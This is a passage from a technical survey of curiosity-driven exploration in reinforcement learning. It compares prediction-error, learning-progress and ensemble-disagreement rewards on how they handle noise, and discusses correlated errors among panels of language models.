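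*Bank Heist*, another Atari game, has a similar trap. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and dropping dynamite on the police, and the banks move to random positions whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. An agent using Pathak's features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' new positions nor the explosions. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that as the agent developed this habit, its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. The score therefore gave the false impression that the agent was exploring well.

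### Random network distillation

The agent that Burda and colleagues proposed in their second paper predicts something that contains no noise. It has two networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The second, the predictor, trains on the observations the agent has collected and tries to produce the same numbers. The reward is the remaining difference:

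r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are meaningless in themselves, but a network usually does better on inputs like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that the observation is new. In a small test with handwritten digits, the predictor trained mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples grew.

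The method seemed safer because the agent predicts f(x), which depends only on an observation it has already seen, instead of forecasting what will happen next. For a coin flip, it only has to learn what f gives for a picture of each side, which takes a few flips. The predictor can also represent the target exactly, because the designers choose both networks. In principle, these two properties remove noise and the limits of the model as sources of error. On *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, the method averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753, and its best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

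The argument works for a coin because a coin has only two sides, but it may fail for television static. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, the size Atari agents commonly use, can take about 10^17,000 forms, so practically every frame of static is new. Each frame has a definite f(x), but with so many possible inputs, the predictor may never learn f well enough for its error to become small.

*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) tested this in small grids of four and six rooms. One action, which otherwise did nothing, filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. Random network distillation explored well without this action but poorly with it. It also failed in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* when an extra action replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs.

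A more recent test, in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used a much milder kind of noise. It placed agents in a four-room maze, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other rooms, each observation included an extra random number between 0 and 11, which the agent could not influence. The agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as the agent using a method called SGCRL, and continued to do so after finding the goal.

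The team also divided the maze into 121 cells, or 371 when it counted cells with different values of the random number separately. Random network distillation visited 91% of the 371, and SGCRL visited 36%. Random network distillation must therefore have visited at least 217 of the 250 additional cells, which differed from ordinary cells only in a meaningless number.

Success rates on the task fell modestly, by about 11% from 90% for random network distillation and by about 8% from 98% for SGCRL. The comparison somewhat favours SGCRL because it seeks states whose learned features resemble those of the goal, not novel states, so it is less likely to linger elsewhere. The result is good evidence that noise still attracts agents using random network distillation, but it doesn't show that another form of curiosity would have resisted the noise.

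### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Two repairs keep prediction error as the reward but try to take the noise out of it. (Schmidhuber's own early answer was to reward falls in the error instead.) In the first, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues call an aleatoric mapping agent, the model makes two forecasts, the average outcome μ and the variance σ² around it. For a single number x′, it trains by minimising

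(x′ − μ)²/σ² + λ log σ²

and the agent's reward is

(x′ − μ)² − ησ²

Predicting a larger variance σ² reduces the first term of the training loss but increases the second. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error divided by λ. With λ and η both at 1, the agent learns a variance of 0.25 for the coin, and its average reward from the coin falls to zero. The reward from the lamp also eventually falls to zero, because both the prediction error and the predicted variance shrink.

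In the first test, which involved no actions, a model received an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 and predicted a second image. The second image was identical to the first after a 0 and a random digit from 2 to 9 after a 1. The reward from ordinary squared error stayed much higher for the random images, while the new reward became about equal for both kinds of image. In the grids of rooms, an agent using ordinary squared error visited far fewer places when it had the noise action, but the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. It also outperformed all the other methods in the two video games with random photographs. Without the photographs, random network distillation and Pathak's features did better, partly because the new agent predicted raw pixels.

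These results depended on the settings. The table gives the number of different places the agent found in the grid.

| λ | η | Without noise action | With noise action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 115 | 107 |
| 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 44 | 3 |

The natural choice is λ = 1, because it makes σ² an estimate of the actual variance, but with this setting the agent found only 5 places when it had the noise action. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to the grid's sparse observations, which made the network tend not to predict uncertainty. Setting λ to 0.1 pushes the predicted variance towards ten times the squared error. They also replaced negative rewards with zero in the grids, so overestimating the variance did no visible harm there.

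In *Super Mario Bros.*, the setting that took the agent farthest without noise (a distance of 1,092) was the worst with noise (451). To choose a setting, an agent would need some idea of how noisy its environment was, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

The method also assumes that σ² measures only noise, but σ² is fitted to all the remaining error, including error that a better model could remove. In the earlier example, training runs fail when exactly one of two settings is on. A model that only adds up weights would learn a variance of 0.25 there, and the agent would earn no further reward for exploring a pattern that a slightly richer model would quickly learn. The variance forecast can also be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones an exploration method is meant to seek out.

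### Explaining the outcome afterwards

The second repair measures how well the agent can explain an outcome once it knows the result of any chance events involved. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec et al., 2022) gives the example of a bet that a hidden die will show a six. A player who knows the rules can't predict a loss, but can infer from it that the die showed one to five, which explains the loss. A player who doesn't know the rules can't infer what the die showed or explain the loss, and so has a reason to play again.

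To put this into practice, one network looks at the situation x, the action a and the outcome x′, and produces a summary z of whatever was unforeseeable. A second network, f, tries to reconstruct the outcome from x, a and z. The reward averages

(1/λ)‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log[p(z|x,a) / p(z)]

where λ now sets the balance between the two terms. The first is the reconstruction error. The second averages to a measure of how much z depends on the situation and the action, and without it the method would fail, because z could simply be a copy of the outcome. Every reconstruction would then be perfect and the agent would be curious about nothing.

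z can record which side of the coin came up. That outcome is independent of anything the agent knew or did, so both terms are zero. If z recorded that the lamp came on, it would depend on whether the agent had pressed the button, and the second term would be positive. The reward for the lamp disappears only when f has learned what the button does.

Jarrett and colleagues added this to BYOL-Explore, a strong prediction-error method from 2022 that learns its own features. They compared the original and modified versions, along with random network distillation, in a maze with four moving blocks and a marker behind each. The agents saw only a five-by-five area around them, and their only reward came from curiosity. The table shows how they performed with different kinds of noise.

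| Noise | BYOL-Explore | Random network distillation | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four markers | Reached all four, then lost interest | Reached all four |
| Blocks move at random | Rarely got past the second | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Static in a quarter of frames | Did poorly | Did worse than without static | Did as well, after a slower start |
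| Static whenever the agent chooses to do nothing | Chose it endlessly | Did very badly | Did as well as without noise |

On *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made no progress on curiosity alone, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Compared with its own results without sticky actions, the hindsight version reached about 25% fewer rooms and its average score was about 75% lower. The authors suggest that unreliable controls make the game harder to survive, which no curiosity reward can change. The hindsight version also scored far higher on *Bank Heist*, but this is weaker evidence of exploration because the trapped agent's score rose in that game too. It improved on BYOL-Explore in most of ten difficult Atari games, but with only one run per game. The maze and the two games above had three runs each.

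The method guarantees that the reward reaches zero for pure noise once training is complete, but only if the networks can represent both the real process and its noise exactly. In practice, the reconstruction error became very small but not zero. The method also needs a third network, the critic, to judge whether z depends on the situation and the action. If the critic misses a dependence, z can carry information the agent could have predicted, which lowers the agent's reward for exploring something learnable. Jarrett and colleagues found some such leakage, though the second term removed much of it.

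*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent variant of the rule. It trains features to match each situation and action with what came later in the same run, and rewards the agent where the match is poor. Static that is fresh at every step doesn't help with matching, so the features ignore it, and the method performed equally well with and without a noisy TV. Noise that persists from one step to the next might help with matching and so be harder to ignore. Jarrett and colleagues tested persistent noise on *Montezuma's Revenge* by adding a layer of gradually drifting static over the whole screen. BYOL-Explore performed much worse with the noise, and the hindsight version was less affected.

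### When plain prediction error is enough

Plain prediction error still works well in a nearly deterministic world, because almost every surprise comes from something the agent has yet to learn. The repairs have little noise to remove. BYOL-Explore explored *Montezuma's Revenge* without sticky actions as well as the hindsight version did, with fewer networks to train. Similarly, when a research agent checks how a piece of software responds to fixed inputs, a wrong forecast usually means it has misunderstood the program.

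The rule can also work when noise is equally strong everywhere, because the noise then adds the same amount to every expected reward and leaves their order unchanged. However, in the example of the training runs, the new method's expected reward is only 0.25 higher, while the squared error of a single run has a standard deviation of more than 1.4, so the agent would need many runs to notice the difference. The reward would also never fall to zero, so the agent could not use that as a sign that there was nothing left to learn.

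An agent can also get stuck in a deterministic world if its model cannot predict what happens there. Even on reproducible hardware, the score from every new random seed would surprise the agent, and there are billions of seeds to try.

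## Does rewarding progress in place of error solve the problem?

An agent can flip a coin forever without its forecasts getting any better. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, used this fact to repair his own earlier rule. He made the reward the agent's learning progress, which is the fall in its prediction error:

r = e_before − e_after

Here e_before and e_after are the average errors the agent would make in a situation before and after it learns from its latest experience there. The agent cannot observe these averages directly, so Schmidhuber added a second network that learns how large the error usually is in each situation. After every action, both networks learn from the outcome. The reward is the amount by which the second network's estimate falls, and it is negative if the estimate rises.

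### Why noise earns nothing on average

In the earlier example of the lamp and the coin, the expected squared error for the lamp starts at 0.25 and falls to zero. When the agent adds up its rewards, every estimate between the first and the last cancels, so the total reward for the lamp is 0.25. The coin's expected error starts at 0.25 and settles near 0.28, so its total reward is about −0.03, whether the agent flips it a hundred times or a million, because the small gains and losses from individual flips cancel.

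This works only if the agent compares average errors. Suppose the agent instead drops the second network and compares its errors on a single outcome before and after learning from that outcome. Learning moves the forecast a fifth of the way towards the outcome, so the squared error on it always falls by 36%. The agent then receives an average reward of about 0.10 per flip, forever, and gets stuck on the coin again.

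Schmidhuber tested his version in a simulated world of 100 states that reacted partly at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random.

### Progress on what?

A robot that predicts badly while gripping objects and well while watching a wall can lower its error by turning to the wall. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) pointed out that a rule comparing recent errors with slightly older ones would reward this switch, and might push a robot to keep changing activities without learning any of them.

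Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore measures progress separately for each kind of situation. It sorts the robot's experiences into regions and splits a region in two when it holds too many, at the point that makes the outcomes within each half most alike. Each region has its own predictor and list of errors. Progress is how far a running average of about 25 errors has fallen over the last 15 entries, and the robot usually chooses the action predicted to bring the most progress. A real robot on a baby's play mat began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

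A research agent also needs to track its errors separately for each question. Otherwise, moving from the seed question to an easier one will lower its overall error and look like a discovery.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that see images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, works as follows:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error.
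2. It stores this error in a short queue, together with the observation and action.
3. At regular intervals it updates the dynamics model on its stored experience, and trains a second network, the error model, on the queue. The error model thus learns how large the dynamics model's errors were before the update.
4. The reward for each new step is the error model's prediction minus the updated dynamics model's actual error.

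For static, the reward's two terms have the same average, so the reward averages to zero. Hou and colleagues also prove, assuming bell-curve noise and some further conditions, that an idealised version of the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model's parameters. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that an experience with a larger reward is more informative.

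Each press of the lamp's button multiplies the squared error by 0.64. Because the reward uses a logarithm, every press earns the same amount, about 0.45, even when the error has become negligible. In practice a network's error eventually stops falling, which ends the reward.

In the handwritten-digit test that Mavor-Parker and colleagues used, the reward was about the same for predictable and random images from the start, and reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps and favoured the random images until then.

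The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no reward except curiosity. With a wall of static in the middle room, Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places, 1,434 on average over ten runs. It also visited the most, 1,340, when a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood still. Without noise, a method that rewards unfamiliar observations did best with 1,276, though Learning Progress Monitoring was fewer than ten places behind.

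The advantage was less clear in *MountainCar*, a simple driving task whose noisy version adds an action that freezes the car and returns random readings. The table gives the share of positions and speeds that five of the seven methods covered.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
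| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, but without noise it covered clearly less than ensemble disagreement. Its six-point lead in the noisy version could easily be chance, since there were only five runs and its results had a standard deviation of almost 15 points. In three Atari games, each tested with and without noise, it had the best score in four of the six cases.

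### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader goal, which is to reduce the model's error on everything the agent has visited so far. If the agent adds up these reductions over a whole training run, the intermediate errors cancel as they did for the lamp. Each visit then contributes

r = e_now − e_final

where e_final is the error that will remain when training ends. This rewards the progress still to come rather than the progress just made. The agent can't know e_final in advance, so a network called the critic estimates it:

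1. The model predicts what the agent will see, and the agent measures the error.
2. The model learns from the outcome.
3. The agent measures the model's error on the same outcome again, and the critic learns to predict this second error.
4. The reward is the first error minus the critic's estimate.

The critic only has to learn how hard a place is to predict, not what the agent will see there, so it can become accurate long before the model does.

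The test used a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half had a fixed pattern, while cells in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started just inside the random half and took 35,000 steps. The table shows the model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent in that half.

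| Reward | Error on learnable half | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

One-step progress did worse than moving at random, though far better than raw prediction error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the one-step rule to Schmidhuber, but they tested the shortcut that compares errors on a single outcome, without his learned estimate of reliability. A neural network's updates are less regular than those in the coin example, but the result fits the arithmetic, because learning from a random pattern temporarily lowers the error on that pattern. Random moves were also unusually hard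 to beat, since the learnable half was next to the starting cell and nothing blocked the way.

Noise is very easy to recognise in this grid. If the model forecasts 0.5 for all 200 pixels, its error on a random cell is exactly 7.07 whichever pattern appears, so the critic has almost no scatter to average out. The critic's estimate came within 5% of that value by step 400. The wall of static in the maze has a similar advantage because each error averages over many pixels, but an experiment that returns a single score does not. The grid also allowed about 39 steps per cell, and nothing in it was slow to learn. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that they have not tested the method in larger worlds.

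The critic is described as self-correcting because, if it underestimates the final error of a noisy cell, the reward stays high, the agent returns, and the new visits raise the estimate. Overestimating the final error of a learnable cell is more worrying, because the reward drops and the agent stays away from the evidence that would correct the estimate. In the grid, 30% of moves were random, so the agent kept seeing cells it would otherwise have avoided, but a research agent may not be able to spend 30% of its budget on random choices.

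### A small difference between two noisy numbers

Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent's recent study has lowered its average error by 0.01. If the agent compares the average of n errors from before with the average of n from after, the difference has a standard error of 0.5√(2/n). For the true progress to be twice this standard error, n must be 20,000, which requires 40,000 errors in total. By the same standard, an agent with 100 runs, 50 on each side, could detect only a drop of about 0.2 or more.

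An agent rewarded for progress instead of error no longer gets a steady reward for studying noise, but its progress estimates still vary randomly. On a short record, a question that is pure noise will often appear to show more progress than one on which the agent is really learning.

The agent can measure its progress with far fewer outcomes if it keeps a copy of its old model and tests both versions on the same new outcomes. Most of the scatter then affects both errors equally and cancels. If the outcomes follow a bell curve and the forecast has gone from 0.1 off to exactly right, about 570 outcomes are enough instead of 40,000. They must be outcomes that neither version has learned from, or the comparison repeats the shortcut's mistake. Hou and colleagues considered keeping the old model but decided against it, partly because a single comparison can be negative even when the model has learned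 something. Averaging many comparisons would reduce that problem.

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) measures progress by changes in the model's parameters instead of its errors. In practice, rewarding progress can do worse than rewarding raw error, as it did in WorldLLM, a system that uses a language model to predict a simulated world.

### New questions and long plateaus

Rewarding progress gives an agent no reason to begin a question, because it has not yet made any progress on it. All these agents therefore need some other way to get started. Schmidhuber's agent and the one in the grid took some actions at random, and the grid agent also started with a high expected reward for every cell. Children seem to combine progress with novelty. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where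 characters were hiding in a touchscreen game, and they tended to choose characters that were newer to them as well as those that offered more progress.

Plateaus are a harder problem. Suppose the agent is studying the network that fails on one group of inputs. The agent's prediction error stays at 0.25 for 40 runs, then drops to 0.05 over the next 20, once the agent has enough cases to see the pattern. After 20 runs, the learning curve is as flat as the one for the seed question, so the rule assigns both a value of zero. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the progress so far really is zero. Curiosity-Critic has the same problem, since its critic learns from current errors and would come to treat the plateau as the final error.

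An agent rewarded for progress might give up on a learnable question because progress hasn't started yet. Finzi and colleagues' step-by-step models, for example, improved suddenly once they had enough compute. An agent could set aside part of its budget for questions that show no progress, but how much it needs depends on how long their plateaus last, which it doesn't know.

### Forgetting

A network that learns one task may get worse at another. Suppose an agent has reduced its error on question A to 0.05, and the error rises to 0.20 while it studies question B. When the agent returns to A, it can earn a reward of 0.15 for relearning what it forgot. A rule that measures progress only on the current question does not penalize the agent for forgetting A while it works on B. The agent could alternate between the two questions indefinitely, collecting rewards without any lasting improvement.

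Oudeyer and colleagues avoid much of this by giving each region its own predictor, though this means sharing less between regions. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) recommend using the size of the change in error and ignoring its direction, so that rising error also draws the agent back to tasks that it is forgetting or that have changed.

Counting both gains and losses as positive would bring back the problem with noise if the agent did this with raw measurements, because they would no longer cancel. With errors that scatter by 0.5, two separate averages of 25 errors differ by about 0.11 on average, even if the agent learns nothing. Schmidhuber's 1991 paper contains a variant that would avoid this. A network learns the average change in the model's prediction for each input, and the reward is the size of that average. The random ups and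 downs largely cancel in the averaging, before the agent discards their direction.

### People and infants

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people a choice among four families of cartoon monsters. On each of 250 turns, a participant picked a family, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked, and learned whether the guess was right. Rules of increasing difficulty determined the preferred food in three families, and the preferred food in the fourth was random.

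About half the participants were told to learn as much as possible for a test. They spent 36.9% of their turns on the random family, compared with 23.4% for those who could play as they liked. Trying to learn apparently made people more likely to work on noise, probably because they took a low success rate as a sign they needed more practice. Even so, the participants preparing for a test learned slightly more overall.

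Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using the success rate over the last 15 guesses in a family and the change in success within those 15. For over 70% of people, a model with both factors fitted better than a model with only one. Of those whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not assign people to these strategies, and people who learn quickly have more progress to follow.

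Infants may also lose interest sooner in patterns they cannot learn. In *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain' by attending more to learnable than unlearnable linguistic patterns*, Gerken, Balcomb and Minton (2011) played Russian words to 30 infants of about 17 months until the infants lost interest. Half heard words in which some stems gave a clue to which endings went together, a pattern that infants of this age can learn. The other half heard words without the clue, and earlier studies had found that neither infants nor adults learn the pattern without it. On average, the first group listened for 150 seconds and the second for 84 seconds.

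A second experiment, with 30 other infants, swapped the endings of the learnable words between the two groups of stems. The unlearnable set mixed swapped and original words, so any stem could take any ending. The infants listened to the learnable words for an average of 115 seconds and to the unlearnable ones for 64. The mixed set contained all the same sounds, so the infants were probably not just responding to more interesting syllables. But another 23 infants became too fussy to finish, and listening time is only an indirect measure of whether an infant notices its own progress. Infant rule learning has also been hard to reproduce in a related task. *ManyBabies 3* (2026) tested 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories and found no sign that they had learned simple rules from sequences of syllables.

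## Does disagreement among models point to what can be learned?

An agent has to study a question before it can measure any learning progress on it. Ensemble disagreement avoids this problem, because the agent can calculate it before running an experiment. The agent trains several models to predict the same outcomes and goes where their predictions differ most. The idea comes from methods for choosing training examples, in particular one from 1992 called query by committee. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, turned it into an intrinsic reward:

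r = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here fₖ(x, a) is the k-th model's prediction of what will follow action a in situation x, and f̄(x, a) is the average of all K predictions. The team used five networks, each with its own random starting weights and trained on its own random resample of the agent's data. The formula doesn't use the actual outcome, so the agent can compare actions without trying them.

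### Why the reward for noise disappears

A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average outcome. In the earlier example, three models might at first forecast 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the coin, which gives a reward of about 0.027. After thousands of flips they all forecast about 0.5 and the reward is close to zero, even though their forecasts still miss by about 0.5 on every flip. For the lamp, the models converge on 1 and the reward disappears too.

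Disagreement estimates the reducible part of the variance formula, Var(E[y|θ]), with each of the K models representing one possible value of θ. It leaves out the scatter in y that all the models predict.

The agent has to compare the models' predictions, not their errors. Two models that forecast 0 and 1 for an outcome of 0.5 have equal errors but disagree completely. When Pathak and colleagues tried rewarding differences in error, the agent explored significantly worse.

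They also introduced the test with handwritten digits that Mavor-Parker's team later adapted. Disagreement fell to almost zero for both the predictable and the random images, while prediction error stayed high for the random ones. In a maze with a television and a remote control, the disagreement agent did better than a prediction-error agent. Without the television, the two did about equally well. The disagreement agent also did better than earlier methods in Atari games with sticky actions.

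In a test with a real robot arm, the agent rewarded for disagreement among its models touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The two rewarded agents also differed in training method, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding disagreement.

In the same year, Pranav Shyam and colleagues proposed comparing the models' whole predicted distributions instead of only their averages. This also detects disagreement when the averages match but the distributions have different shapes.

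### Later versions

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan towards situations where an ensemble of models disagrees. The paper treats this disagreement as an approximation to expected information gain, and argues that disagreement falls to zero even in random environments, given enough samples. More recently, *InDRiVE* (2025) used ensemble disagreement to train a world model for autonomous driving without any task reward, and *World Models* (2026), a survey, described it as a stand-in for reducible uncertainty.

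*EpicWorldModel* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a single model that generates random futures, and measures how much those futures differ. This weakens the protection against noise, because a model that has correctly learned that a coin is fair will still generate heads in half of its futures, so their spread never shrinks. The method makes more sense when the futures differ because the agent has not yet looked somewhere, which is the case the paper addresses.

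*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that total spread, like prediction error, is a more reliable guide to what can be learned when noise is equally strong everywhere.

### Attraction to noise in small samples

The argument that noise produces no reward applies only once the models have seen plenty of data. Before that, their forecasts of the average outcome differ because each model has learned from a limited sample. If outcomes have a variance of σ², and each forecast is about as good as an average of n independent outcomes, the variance among the forecasts is about σ²/n. The reward therefore starts out proportional to the noise variance and falls slowly as n grows.

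Suppose a research agent has 100 training runs to estimate the average score of its new method on two benchmarks. Scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points on one benchmark and 0.5 points on the other.

| Runs on that benchmark | Disagreement, noisy benchmark | Disagreement, quiet benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

After one run on each benchmark, the agent chooses the noisy one, where the disagreement would fall to 0.25 only after 100 runs. It therefore runs the noisy benchmark 99 times and the quiet one once. In general, this rule divides the runs in proportion to the variance of the noise.

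Some of this is justified, because a noisier average takes more runs to measure. But the split that minimizes the two estimates' combined variance is about 91 runs to 9. That split gives a combined variance of 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the agent that follows disagreement.

Rewarding disagreement is still far better than rewarding prediction error. Over 100 visits to a source of noise, an agent rewarded for prediction error would earn at least 100σ². An agent rewarded for disagreement would earn about 5.2σ² over the first 100 visits and only 0.7σ² over the next 100.

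Dividing the disagreement by the noise variance would remove the bias, since both benchmarks would then score 1/n. But the agent would need to know how noisy each benchmark is. *CIG* (2026), which builds on Plan2Explore's ensemble, estimates the noise from the errors of the ensemble's average prediction. It assumes one noise level for the whole environment, so it can't account for one benchmark having a hundred times the variance of another.

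### Disagreement agents in noisy environments

The evidence from simulated worlds is mixed. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that in small grids of rooms, a disagreement agent kept its advantage in exploration whether or not they added an action that filled half of its view with random values. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the added action showed random photographs, the agent got stuck on the noise. It did much worse still in *Super Mario Bros.* when random pixels replaced the photographs. The aleatoric mapping agent, which subtracts the noise it predicts, was the only method that did not fail badly in that test.

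They suggest that an ensemble's estimate breaks down when the trap contains many new states. The models predict the next view from the current one, so after a random photograph they start from a view they have never been trained on, and their predictions need not agree. Repeated visits then don't add up to a large n. An earlier version of the work fits this explanation. In it, the ensemble predicted numbers along a line, with a smooth curve in one zone and fresh random values in another. Similar inputs could recur in this task, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that disagreement fell over time in both zones.

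This may not be the whole explanation, because the random half-views in the grids could also take a very large number of forms. The agents in the grids also received a task reward, while those in the video games had only a curiosity reward.

Hou and colleagues conclude that agents rewarded for uncertainty do eventually stop watching noisy TVs, but only after wasting many samples. This matches the σ²/n calculation.

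### Agreement without knowledge

Models can also agree because they share the same limitation. In the earlier example of training runs that fail when exactly one of two settings is on, every logistic regression in an ensemble will converge on a 50% chance of failure. Their disagreement is then zero, so the agent treats a fully predictable outcome as noise. Training more regressions of the same kind would not help.

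Missing inputs have the same effect. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies robots whose models take a fixed set of visual features as input. If those features don't record how heavy a box is, for example, all the models will predict the same average movement when the robot pushes it. Weighing the box would make its movement easier to predict, but for models limited to those features, the effect of its weight is irreducible noise. The paper also reports that when some world models are used to plan many steps ahead, the predicted sequences drift back towards familiar situations, where the ensemble agrees, even as they move further from what would really happen.

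Young proves that disagreement can mismeasure uncertainty in two other ways. If the training objective has a single best solution, all the models approach it as training continues, so their disagreement goes to zero whatever the size of the ensemble, even though the uncertainty about the problem may not have changed.

If many solutions fit the data equally well, disagreement among models depends on how the designers set the starting weights. In a linear model with more weights than data points, training leaves some combinations of weights at their random starting values. Making those starting values ten times as large makes the disagreement a hundred times as large on the same data. The models would still rank inputs correctly in this simple case, because every score changes by the same factor. But an agent could not use a fixed level of disagreement to decide when to stop studying a question.

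### Disagreement in larger models

Disagreement among models may shrink as the models get larger, which could make it a worse guide to what they don't know. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows why this could happen if a large model acts like an average of several smaller ones. Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles, divided them into groups, and averaged the predictions within each group. Averaging 12 models cuts the variance between groups to about a twelfth of the variance between single models. The groups therefore agreed much more than the single models did, even about pictures of house numbers, which none of them had trained on. The averages hid the disagreement that remained within each group, and disagreement between groups was a somewhat less reliable sign that a picture was unfamiliar.

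Kirsch suggests that a wide neural network might act like such a group, with many parts whose differences average out before the final answer. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network, and these recovered most of the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble.

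This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the practical effect varies. In the digit experiment, the wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, because the ranking held although the scores shrank. When other researchers trained similar networks on colour photographs, the ranking became clearly worse. An agent that only ranks questions may lose little from the collapse, but one that drops every question below a fixed level of disagreement could drop learnable ones.

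### Polling several language models

A research agent could have several language models predict an experiment's result and run the experiment if their predictions differ. It should request probabilities or averages, because if it requests a single outcome for a fair coin flip, one model may answer "heads" and another "tails" even though both would assign heads a 50% chance. The predictions also won't converge as results arrive unless the agent shows the models those results.

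A larger concern is that the models have learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models' errors could become more alike as models improve.

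Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

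For an agent choosing what to study, though, the panel is more useful than this suggests. It gave the wrong verdict on about 280 of 1,000 questions, and at least one judge dissented on about 250 of those. An agent that studied the questions on which judges disagreed would have covered around nine in ten of the panel's errors, but also about 430 questions that the panel got right. It would have skipped the other 29 errors, which were unanimous. Some of these may not be real errors, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people and people disagree on many of the questions.

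*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the vote got wrong. Disagreement here does little to identify the right answer, but it is a fairly good sign that a question needs more work.

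Questions that every model gets wrong are harder to deal with. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The count is small, and models that are all wrong may still give different answers, which an agent would notice. But low correlations between pairs don't rule out failures that the whole group shares.

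Measuring confidence may not expose these errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small comparison in which GPT-4.1 and Claude tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when asked again.

### Different models or better ones?

Choosing models from different companies seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may help less than expected. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

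p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

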